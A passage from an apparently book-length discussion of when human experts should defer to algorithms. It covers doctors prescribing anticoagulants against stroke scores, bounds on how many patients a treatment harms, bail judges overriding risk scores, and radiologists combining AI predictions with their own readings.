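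Whether the doctors do better than the CHADS2 score depends almost entirely on how extra bleeding varies between patients. In a simulation based on actual prescriptions, none of the doctors do better than the score when extra bleeding is unrelated to benefit. When it is proportional to risk, more than 90% do, and following the score strictly can be worse than choosing patients at random.

The trials can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Across trials, the extra bleeding rose by 0.30 points for each point of bleeding risk, but the standard error was 0.42, so this is compatible with no relationship. Within the trials, the predicted bleeding risk matched actual bleeding well among patients who took the drug, which suggests that harm rises with risk. But the predicted risk failed to predict bleeding among untreated patients, whom it should have fitted best, so relying on it would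 be unwise.

Abaluck and colleagues respond with a cautious rule that gives the best result they can guarantee whichever assumption is true. It favours patients whose stroke risk falls a lot with treatment, but adjusts for bleeding until the treated patients have the same average bleeding risk as everyone else. Chan, in an abstract of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, adds that ranking patients by the pooled choices of many doctors also works better than strictly following the existing guidelines. One doctor's judgement is very noisy, and pooling removes that noise.

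A patient with a high stroke risk and a low bleeding risk should take the drug under either assumption, so she has good reason to question a doctor who advises against it. If both her risks are high, the trials don't show that her doctor is wrong.

### What even a perfect trial cannot show

With more patients and better records, researchers could in principle determine how the drug's effect varies between groups, but not how many individuals it makes worse off, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug.

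Suppose a perfect trial assigns decisions at random to a system or to humans, and good outcomes follow in 90% of cases under the system and 85% under humans. Everyone belongs to one of four types. Let a be the share who do well either way, b the share who do well only under the system, c the share who do well only under humans, and d the share who do badly either way. The trial gives two equations:

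a + b = 0.90 and a + c = 0.85.

Subtracting one from the other gives b − c = 0.05, so the system helps five percentage points more people than it harms. The share harmed, c, can't be negative. It also can't be above 10%, because everyone it harms is among the 10% who do badly under the system (c + d = 0.10). Every value from 0 to 10% fits the results, and the extremes describe very different systems:

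| Type of person | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Does well either way (a) | 85% | 75% |
| Does well only under the system (b) | 5% | 15% |
| Does well only under humans (c) | 0% | 10% |
| Does badly either way (d) | 10% | 0% |

In general, if good outcomes have probability p_S under the system and p_H under humans,

max(0, p_H − p_S) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p_H, 1 − p_S).

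A larger trial would make the 90% and the 85% more precise without narrowing this range.

Recording more about people can narrow the range for the harmed share. Suppose that in one half of the population the system scores 99% and humans 80%, while in the other half the system scores 81% and humans 90%. The overall averages are still 90% and 85%. The formula gives a harmed share of 0 to 1% in the half where the system does better, and 9% to 19% in the half where humans do. Across the whole population, the share is therefore between 4.5% and 10%. Some people must be worse off under the system, and most of them are in the half where humans do better.

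Researchers can test both options on the same person when the effects wear off, but they can't undo a stroke to try the other treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, describe a study in which volunteers took each of two versions of a drug twice, and researchers compared how much reached the blood. Even with these repeated tests, the average over all the volunteers was a better guide to a person's response than that person's own measurements, which were too noisy.

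### Does the share harmed matter to a patient?

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that patients should care about the share harmed, and that researchers can narrow the range by combining a trial with data on what people choose for themselves. They invent a drug for a deadly disease. The trial results for men and women are the same, but a survey of people who were free to choose shows a large difference:

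| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with the drug (trial) | 49% | 49% |
| Survive without it (trial) | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug (survey) | 70% | 70% |
| Survive, among those who choose it | 70% | 27% |
| Survive, among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |

On the trial alone, the drug could save between 28% and 49% of each sex, and kill anywhere from none to 21%.

The survey narrows this to a single figure for each sex. Among men, 70% choose the drug and 70% of those survive, which is 49% of all men. The same share would survive if every man took the drug, so the men who avoid it would all die if they took it. These avoiders are 30% of men, and 70% of them survive without the drug, so it would kill 21% of men. If no men took the drug, 21% would survive, and the avoiders account for all of them. Every man who chooses the drug would therefore die without it, so it saves the 49% of men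 who choose it and survive.

Women who choose the drug and survive make up only 19% of all women. If every woman took it, 49% would survive, so the other 30 percentage points must come from the women who avoid it. They make up 30% of women, so all of them would survive on the drug. It also kills none of the women who choose it, because they, like the men who choose it, would all die without it. The drug therefore saves 28% of women and harms none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has serious cause for concern.

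Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". If nobody knows which option a man would choose, the drug raises his chance of survival from 21% to 49%, and they argue that this is all he needs to know. Suppose his doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that the chance of benefit must be at least three times the chance of harm. Since 49% is less than three times 21%, the doctor would withhold the drug. If every doctor did the same, 21% of men would survive instead of 49%.

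They add that the problem disappears if the doctor can find out what the man would choose. Men who want the drug have a 70% chance of survival with it and none without it, while men who want to avoid it have no chance with it and a 70% chance without it. Giving each man what he would choose therefore saves 70% of them. This is an ordinary use of conditional average effects, with the man's preference as one of his features. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) shows more generally that, with the same data and Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful.

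Mueller and Pearl give an example that shows why someone might still care. A drug relieves pain, and the death rate among patients is 10% with or without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. Mueller and Pearl think that everyone would happily take the drug if it were harmless, but that patients who didn't badly need the pain relief would be frightened off if it killed some and saved others. Yet a patient who can't tell which group she is in has a 10% chance of dying in either case. She has a reason to refuse the pain relief only if being killed by a treatment is worse than dying of the disease. Some people think it is, and that isn't irrational, but no trial or survey can show whether they should think so.

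The method also needs assumptions that rarely hold. The people in the trial and in the survey must be alike, including in what they would choose. Dawid and Senn cite TARGET, an arthritis trial made up of two sub-studies with almost identical designs. The patients in the two sub-studies differed noticeably at the start, and those who took the same drug had different results. The people in a trial and a market survey are likely to differ much more. Mueller and Pearl also chose numbers that give exact answers. With another set of survey results, Dawid and Senn find only that the drug harms between 0 and 12% of patients.

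For a patient who has to choose now, Dawid and Senn have the better argument. The share harmed matters more to researchers, because it is the most that outcomes could improve by identifying the exceptions. In the earlier example, where 90% of outcomes are good, a test that identified everyone the system harms would gain nothing if it harms nobody, but could raise good outcomes to 100% if it harms 10%. In Mueller and Pearl's example, such a test would raise survival from 49% to 70% for men and leave it unchanged for women.

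### When two good models disagree about a patient

Even if a patient needs only conditional average effects, two good models may give her different ones. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, cite a study by Kent and Shah of three validated scores for the risk of heart disease. Guidelines recommended aspirin for high-risk patients but not for low-risk ones. For at least 60% of the patients who might have received aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

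Roth and colleagues, whose example of Kasey came up earlier, designed a procedure called Reconcile for such disagreements. It needs data on outcomes and a tolerance for how far apart two predictions can be. It then works as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than the tolerance. If there are very few such people, stop.
2. Divide them into those for whom model A predicts the higher risk and those for whom model B does, and take the larger group. Without this division, the differences could cancel out.
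3. Measure how often the outcome actually happened in that group. The models predict different averages for it, so at least one of them must be wrong.
4. Take the model that is further off, and shift its predictions for that group up or down until their average matches the measured rate.
5. Go back to the first step with the corrected model.

Suppose the models agree about 800 of 1,000 patients. For the other 200, model A predicts a 10% risk of stroke and model B predicts 30%. In the records, 52 of the 200, or 26%, had a stroke. Model A is off by 16 points and model B by 4, so A's prediction for these patients goes up to 26%. The models now differ by 4 points, so they agree if the tolerance is five.

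The process always ends, because each correction makes a model more accurate. Shifting the predictions for a group by a gap g lowers the average squared error by g² times the group's share of the population, here 0.16² × 0.2 = 0.005. The error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. The amount of data needed depends on how closely the models must agree and for how many people, but not on how complicated the models are. When two equally accurate models disagree substantially, the disagreement can therefore be used to build a better one.

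Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the models can agree and still be wrong about individuals. The 200 patients might each have had a 26% chance of a stroke, or 52 of them might have been certain to have one and 148 certain not to. The outcomes would look the same. A patient in this group learns that a 10% estimate from either model is no longer justified, but she doesn't learn that 26% is her own true risk.

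Chang and colleagues extend the procedure to treatment effects. The models now predict how much the drug would help a patient, and the procedure has to correct them using the average effect among the patients on whom they disagree. The drug's effect on a single patient can't be observed, but a trial can estimate the average effect by comparing treated and untreated patients in that group.

Testing which of two models is right about the patients they disagree on takes a lot of data. Suppose one model predicts that the drug prevents two strokes per 100 of these patients and the other predicts six. If about 10% have strokes without the drug and 5% with it, a trial of 200 of them would estimate the benefit only to within about seven percentage points, which couldn't rule out either model. Estimating it to within two points would take about 2,700 patients. The eight anticoagulant trials together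 had about 4,700, so their data could settle a disagreement about most patients but not one about an unusual few.

### What calibration leaves open

A doctor might reassure a patient that her risk score is calibrated for people like her. If it gives her a 20% risk of stroke, then 20% of women with that score have strokes, and so do 20% of people with diabetes who have that score. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this doesn't determine what the score means for her, because she belongs to many groups and showing that the score is calibrated in one doesn't show that it is calibrated in the others.

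Suppose 400 patients have a score of 20%, with 100 in each of the groups below, and this is how many of them have strokes:

| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 10% |
| Men | 10% | 30% |

The score is right for women, for men, for people with diabetes and for people without it, because the rate in each group is 20%. But it is wrong for everyone in the table when we consider sex and diabetes together. Based on those two features, a woman with diabetes has a 30% risk, and her age or kidney function could change that figure again.

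Checking the four combined groups would reveal this problem, but it couldn't rule out the same problem in smaller groups. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor you can define a group containing only the people it gets wrong. Hu is mainly disputing the claim, common in debates about fair algorithms, that a calibrated score means the same thing for members of different groups, but the objection applies just as well to a patient who wants to know her own risk. Reconcile doesn't answer the objection, but it does let anyone force a correction by building a rival model that disagrees with the original about enough people, whichever groups the original designers thought to check.

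But a patient may not need to settle on one figure, because she only has to decide whether to take the drug. As Dawid and Senn note, it is enough to know whether the effect is positive or negative. Medical Xpress (2018) reported a study that used stroke rates from four sets of patients to work out the best CHA2DS2-VASc score at which to start anticoagulants. The best score was three with rates from the ATRIA study, two with those from a Swedish cohort, one with those from a stroke prevention study, and zero with those from the Danish national registry. All four sets would favour the drug for a patient who scores four, so unless she is unusually likely to bleed, she doesn't need to know which set she most resembles. A patient who scores one would be advised to take the drug based on the Danish rates but not the Swedish ones.

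## Judges who override a bail risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually takes only minutes to decide whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or get arrested again. Judges can override the score and often do. In this section, the person who might defer is a judge who thinks the score is wrong about a defendant.

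Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, bail judges there must release most defendants and consider only the risk of misconduct, which means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The city's algorithm adds up points for such things as age, earlier arrests, pending charges and being on parole, and sorts defendants into six risk levels. It recommends detaining those at the highest risk level for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and releasing the rest. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

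### Outcomes nobody can see

Researchers could use trials that gave the drug to some patients and not to others to check the doctors who departed from a stroke score, but no such trials exist for jailing defendants. A defendant in jail can't skip court or commit a new offence outside, so nobody learns what the people a judge detained would have done if released. The decisions researchers want to evaluate therefore also determine which outcomes they can see, a difficulty they call the selective-labels problem.

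Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The score would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Nine of those 70 committed misconduct, and the judge jailed the other ten. The score's rate would be 11% (9/80) if none of those ten would have committed misconduct and 24% (19/80) if all of them would have, so the judge could be better or worse than the score.

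The ten may differ from the 70 because the judge chose to detain them. They are probably riskier if she saw something alarming in the file, but they may be safer if her reason was a bad one. Angelova and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, their data are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

### Comparing each judge with the score at her own release rate

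Judges also differ in how strict they are. A judge who releases only the safest-looking defendants may see little misconduct without being any better than her colleagues at telling who is risky. A fair test of her predictions therefore has to hold the number of releases fixed. If judge j releases a share R of defendants, and a share M_j of those she releases commit misconduct, the measure is

ΔM_j = M_j − M_s(j),

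where M_s(j) is the misconduct rate that would result if the algorithm released the same share R, starting with the lowest scores. This is the switching effect for that judge, counted in misconduct avoided. It is zero for a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but draws the line in a different place, and positive for one whose own ranking is worse.

An influential 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues used a similar comparison and found that an algorithm could do much better than bail judges working alone. The judges in the newer study could already see the score, so the comparison tests what they add by overriding it.

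The remaining task is to estimate M_s(j), which depends on the unseen outcomes. Angelova and colleagues start from how the court assigns cases. The court runs day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so among defendants arrested at similar times, the assignment of judges is close to random. The judges therefore see much the same mix of people.

Next, they take everyone with a score below some cutoff. Each judge releases a different share of this group, so the researchers can plot misconduct against the share released, fit a straight line, and extend it to 100%. For instance, if judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and those who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if a judge released the whole group, including the people most judges detain. At the lower cutoffs, the line doesn't have to extend far, because some judges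 release nearly everyone.

Repeating this for nine cutoffs gives a curve for the algorithm. Its estimated misconduct rate is 11.5% if it releases the safest 69% of defendants, 13.8% if it releases 84.5%, and 14.7% if it releases everyone. A judge who releases 84.5% of defendants and sees a 16% misconduct rate is therefore 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Finally, the researchers correct the spread of these differences for chance, since some judges will look good or bad through luck.

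### How the judges did

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average (standard error 0.5), an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

The comparison with chance is less secure than the others. The estimated misconduct rate for all defendants is 14.7%, so random release would give that rate however many people a judge released. The defendants judges actually released had a rate of 15.9%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% for those they detained, which would make the detained group safer than the released group. That would be remarkable, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the detained group's rate could be as high as 20% within the usual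 margin of error.

The researchers repeated the analysis with other definitions and methods. In every version most judges did worse than the algorithm, but the share who did worse than chance varied widely:

| Analysis | Worse than the algorithm | Worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |
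| Other cases only | 81% | 80% |
| Fitting a curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |

The first result also holds under more cautious assumptions about the unseen outcomes. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, 87% to 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

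The judges look slightly worse when compared with a more sophisticated algorithm. The researchers built a machine-learning model of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues had used, with the same inputs as the points system. It lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

### What set the better judges apart

To see what the better judges had in common, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into a "high-skill" group of 19 and a "low-skill" group of 43. A judge counted as high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group includes some who probably did worse. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. The 1.5-point advantage would probably shrink in new cases through regression to the mean, because the researchers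 used the same cases to choose the group and to measure its performance.

The two groups of judges had similar experience, demographics and party affiliations, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often. The better judges also tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so their accuracy did not come from being less fair. The only personal trait that clearly mattered was having worked in the police. Former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group (standard error 12). The researchers tested eight characteristics, so there was about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant by luck. But defendants' misconduct rates under former officers were also 2.5 points worse relative to the algorithm, with a standard error of only 0.7, which is hard to put down to luck.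 A police career still isn't a good test of an individual judge, because it explains only about 15% of the measured variation in performance.

Both groups of judges used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. When the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone, the predicted decisions led to almost the same misconduct for both groups. The better judges did about 1.7 points better than the model of their own decisions, while the others did about 2.8 points worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from private information, which helped the better judges and misled the others.

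Some of this information was in the report that the judges read before each hearing. An out-of-state address is a weak predictor of misconduct, but the weaker judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with one than someone else with the same score. For the better judges, the gap was 3 points. In a survey that 28 judges completed, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to race. The survey is small, but court records are consistent with its results on money and drugs. The weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set monetary bail, while the better ones were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. The difference for mental health treatment was only 1.3 points and could be due to chance.

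Treatment and supervision may also reduce misconduct directly. If they do, part of the better judges' advantage comes from ordering them rather than from predicting better, and other judges could order them too without overriding the score's risk estimates.

The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Judges sometimes see a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the four shifts after such a case, release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the better ones. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released stayed about the same, so the extra caution seems to have achieved nothing.

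### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that dozens of US jurisdictions have adopted. A judge saw the score in a randomly chosen half of cases. In each case the judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. The judge could err by setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, or by giving a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again.

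Randomisation gets round the selective-labels problem when researchers compare decisions made with the score to decisions made without it. Among defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, researchers can observe the behaviour of those who got one but can't identify those who were needlessly given cash bail. Random assignment makes the total share of these defendants the same in both halves of the trial. If showing the score raises the share who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble by two points, it must therefore lower the share needlessly given cash bail by two points.

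On this measure, seeing the score made no significant difference to either kind of error, although the judge agreed with the score slightly more often after seeing it.

The score alone is harder to evaluate because it never decided a case by itself. Where the judge and the score agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the disagreements matter. According to the 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the two disagreed in about 30% of cases where the judge didn't see the score. In 20.7% of all these cases, the judge gave a signature bond although the score recommended cash bail, and in 9.4% the judge set cash bail although the score recommended a signature bond. Outcomes are visible only in the first group.

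About a quarter of defendants in the trial were arrested again. If the same was true of the first group, following the score would have meant needless bail for three quarters of that group, or 15.5% of all defendants. It would have spared at most the 9.4% in the second group, so by this rough calculation needless bail would have risen by at least six percentage points. Using a more careful version of this argument, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone led to substantially more needless bail than the judge did and was not significantly better at identifying people who would be arrested again.

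Whether that makes the judge better overall depends on how bad each error is. The researchers found clear evidence for preferring the judge if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the evidence was inconclusive, and no weighting they tried gave clear evidence for preferring the score.

They also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that is now well behind the best, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. It had only the same few facts about each defendant, so the test is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole case file.

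These data were interim and covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. The final results appear in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Defendants were arrested again in 28% of cases with the score and 27% of cases without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The score also had no effect on missed court dates or on days in jail.

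### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies differ most in how they treat strictness. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25%, and the researchers compared the two without adjusting for this difference. If a quarter of defendants would be arrested again, setting bail at random for 36% of defendants would impose it needlessly on 27% of all defendants, while setting it at random for 25% would impose it needlessly on 19%. The eight-point difference comes entirely from strictness. Angelova and colleagues remove this effect by adjusting the algorithm's cutoff so that it releases as many people as the judge does. The Dane County judge may therefore have been right to reject recommendations that were too strict, even if the score ranked defendants as well as the judge did.

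Whether the judge or the score is stricter also varies from place to place. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. When judges didn't see the score, they released only 18% of defendants without cash bail, while the score recommended doing so for 66%. A comparison of needless bail that ignored strictness would probably favour the judge in Wisconsin and the score in Utah.

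The scores also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city built its own score and tested it on local defendants, and it predicted nearly as well as a machine-learning model. In Dane County, Danser and colleagues found that people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. They also estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants there. If so, even a perfect score could not have reduced misconduct much through bail decisions.

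The judges may also have had different amounts of private information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video, lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. Prosecution and defence lawyers both took part in the Dane County hearings and could tell the judge things that no score contained.

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic study had the score, so the study can't show how they would have done without it. The Wisconsin trial tested this and found that the score neither helped nor harmed. The trial's separate analysis of cases where the judge went against the score found no clear sign that seeing the score led to better overrides.

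### Can a judge know that she is one of the 10%?

A judge who hears that one in ten of her colleagues beats the algorithm may think she is one of them, but her record probably isn't long enough to show whether she is. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic study released about 500 defendants. With a misconduct rate of around 15%, chance alone gives that judge's rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. For a judge with only 100 cases, the standard error is 3.9 points, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm.

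Before the correction for chance, 15 of the 62 judges had lower misconduct than the algorithm. After it, the estimated share is 10%, or about six judges. If the true differences between judges and the chance errors both follow normal distributions, and every judge's record is equally noisy, then roughly four of the 15 really are better than the algorithm, so a judge who appears to beat it has about a one in four chance of really doing so. About two other judges are better than the algorithm but look worse.

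The better judges do exist. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For each additional point in the gap predicted from a judge's earlier cases, the judge did 0.69 points worse in the later half (standard error 0.27). But the researchers say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable, and the rules of deployment would have to settle how many decisions it takes to certify one judge. Until she has better evidence, a judge in that city should assume that her overrides do more harm than good.

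This applies to her overrides as a whole, but some individual ones may still be sound. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that a judge may need to override a recommendation because of errors in the data or unusual facts about the case. If the file contains someone else's convictions, the judge has found one of Meehl's broken legs and should ignore the score. An out-of-state address or a shocking case earlier in the week is a much weaker reason to override it.

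### Aims other than preventing misconduct

Higher misconduct among the defendants a judge releases doesn't prove that she predicts badly, because she may be considering more than the risk of misconduct. Suppose she can release only one of two defendants. One has a 20% risk of misconduct and two children at home, and the other has a 15% risk and no dependants. If she releases the parent, she will look less skilled than the algorithm even if she knows both risks exactly.

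Angelova and colleagues tested this objection. When they weighted offences by their cost to society, the results were similar, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. They also divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. This makes it unlikely that the weaker judges did worse only because they favoured one of those groups. They may have been concerned about a defendant's children or job, which the researchers did not test separately. But the law in that city doesn't let bail judges weigh such things for their own sake, so a judge who did would be failing at the task the law sets.

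Judges respond to pressures other than risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three researchers found that judges facing re-election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied judges in Kentucky, who could already see risk predictions when the state began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants in June 2011. For defendants near the cutoff, the recommendation itself raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed a recommendation. Some judges may therefore defer to a score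 to protect themselves, whatever they think of its accuracy.

Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does nothing, not how much an intervention would help. Two defendants may each have a 30% risk of a new arrest without cash bail. If bail would cut the risk to 10% for one and leave it at 30% for the other, the case for imposing it on the first is much stronger, but the score treats them alike. A judge who could tell them apart would have a good reason to depart from the score, although neither the mid-Atlantic study nor the Wisconsin trial shows that judges can.

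A judge can also defer to the algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk without accepting its recommendation on how many to detain. The evidence against the typical judge concerns her ranking. How much risk to accept in return for keeping people out of jail is a question of values, and the mid-Atlantic results give a judge no reason to change her answer. If she thinks the recommendations are too harsh, she can set a higher cutoff score for detention and still follow the algorithm's ranking.

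## Radiologists who are shown an AI's predictions

The bail judges could see a risk score before they decided, and most of them still did worse than the score would have done alone. Many radiologists now similarly see an AI's predictions next to the scan. The person in this section is the decider, a radiologist who can follow the AI's prediction, ignore it or combine it with her own reading. In the main experiment on this question, combining the two didn't help radiologists on average, even though it sounds like the safest choice because extra information shouldn't hurt someone who uses it well.

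### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether each one needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition but used only the X-ray.

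Each radiologist read X-rays under all four combinations of two conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, which the AI did not have. This information can change how an X-ray should be interpreted. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung suggests pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

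Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The results were similar when they defined the standard in other ways. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition is given a higher probability than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's estimate scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked.

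Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses in accuracy. Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. Few X-rays had a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where the AI is confident that a condition is present. The predictions also improved accuracy among radiologists who were unsure and reduced it among those who were already confident that the condition was absent.

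### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

A radiologist who weighed evidence perfectly would not become less accurate on average by seeing more of it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without the AI. They fitted a model that amounts to

final odds = (own odds)^d × (AI's evidence)^b.

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is measured by how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. For a perfect reasoner, d and b would both equal 1, and she would judge the AI's evidence in light of what she had already seen. The estimates were 0.88 for d and 0.26 for b. The model also fitted best on the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their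 own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist thinks a particular patient has a 50% chance of having it, and the AI's figure is 30%. On its own, 30% is evidence for the condition, because it is higher than the 10% she would start from without seeing the patient. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.9. With a weight of 0.26, the factor becomes 3.9^0.26 = 1.4. Her own odds were 1, so they rise to 1.4, which is a probability of 59%. Whether that is too high or too low depends on how the AI's evidence relates to hers:

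| What the AI's 30% tells her | Correct estimate | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Something entirely new | 79% | 59% |
| Nothing new, because it reflects a shadow she has already seen | 50% | 59% |
| Good news, because shadows like this usually get a higher figure | 33% | 59% |

The last row assumes that, among X-rays that look like this to her, the AI gives a figure of 30% half as often when the patient has the condition as when the patient doesn't.

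If her only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, seeing its predictions would never make her decisions worse, because she would move in the right direction but not far enough. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap between its evidence and hers, and telling her to trust the AI more wouldn't fix that. If she gave its evidence full weight but still treated it as independent of her own, she would say 79% in all three situations, which is right in one and much too high in the other two.

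In the experiment, treating the evidence as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction in 23% of readings, and seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error in those readings by 4 percentage points. In another 25%, the evidence pointed in the right direction and looked no stronger than it was, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52%, it pointed in the right direction but looked stronger than it was, and the error rose by 3 points. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost exactly cancel out.

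### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists can't combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment well, a hospital may do better to choose between the two. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how best to choose in each case, based on the AI's prediction. The hospital can let the AI decide, let a radiologist decide without seeing the prediction, or let a radiologist decide after seeing it. The comparison counts the harm from errors under each option, plus $10 for the radiologist's time in the two that involve one. The researchers estimated from the radiologists' own choices that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

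For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should decide without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every patient to an unassisted radiologist, this policy makes fewer errors and saves about $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time. It works because the AI alone does better than a radiologist with AI when it gives a very low probability of cloudy areas, but worse than a radiologist alone when it gives a middling probability.

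If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would instead show them the AI's prediction in every case they handled. At a cost of $10,000 per missed diagnosis, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist's input would not change the answer.

In practice, the savings could be smaller. The calculation considers one condition at a time, but using AI to settle one question saves little time if a radiologist still has to look at the X-ray for another reason. Radiologists may also behave differently once they realise that they get only the cases that are hard for the AI. A later section covers other ways of dividing the work, in which a system is trained on past cases to choose which new ones to hand over.

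A radiologist whose hospital shows her every prediction can still apply part of this result. She can write down her own estimate before looking at the AI's, then accept the AI's answer when it gives a very low probability and keep her own when the AI's probability is in the middle. The right cut-offs depend on the AI and the condition, so she shouldn't use those from an experiment with a 2019 model.

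A better AI would change who should decide. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own. The effect of improving the AI depends on how much of its information she already has. If the overlap is small, she does best with the AI's help at first, but the AI does better alone once it improves enough. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, a better one improves them, and a still better one should replace her. If the overlap is large, she should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace her, with no stage in between where using its help is best. In this model, a good enough AI should always decide alone, unless people also get better at using it.

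### Which radiologists gain

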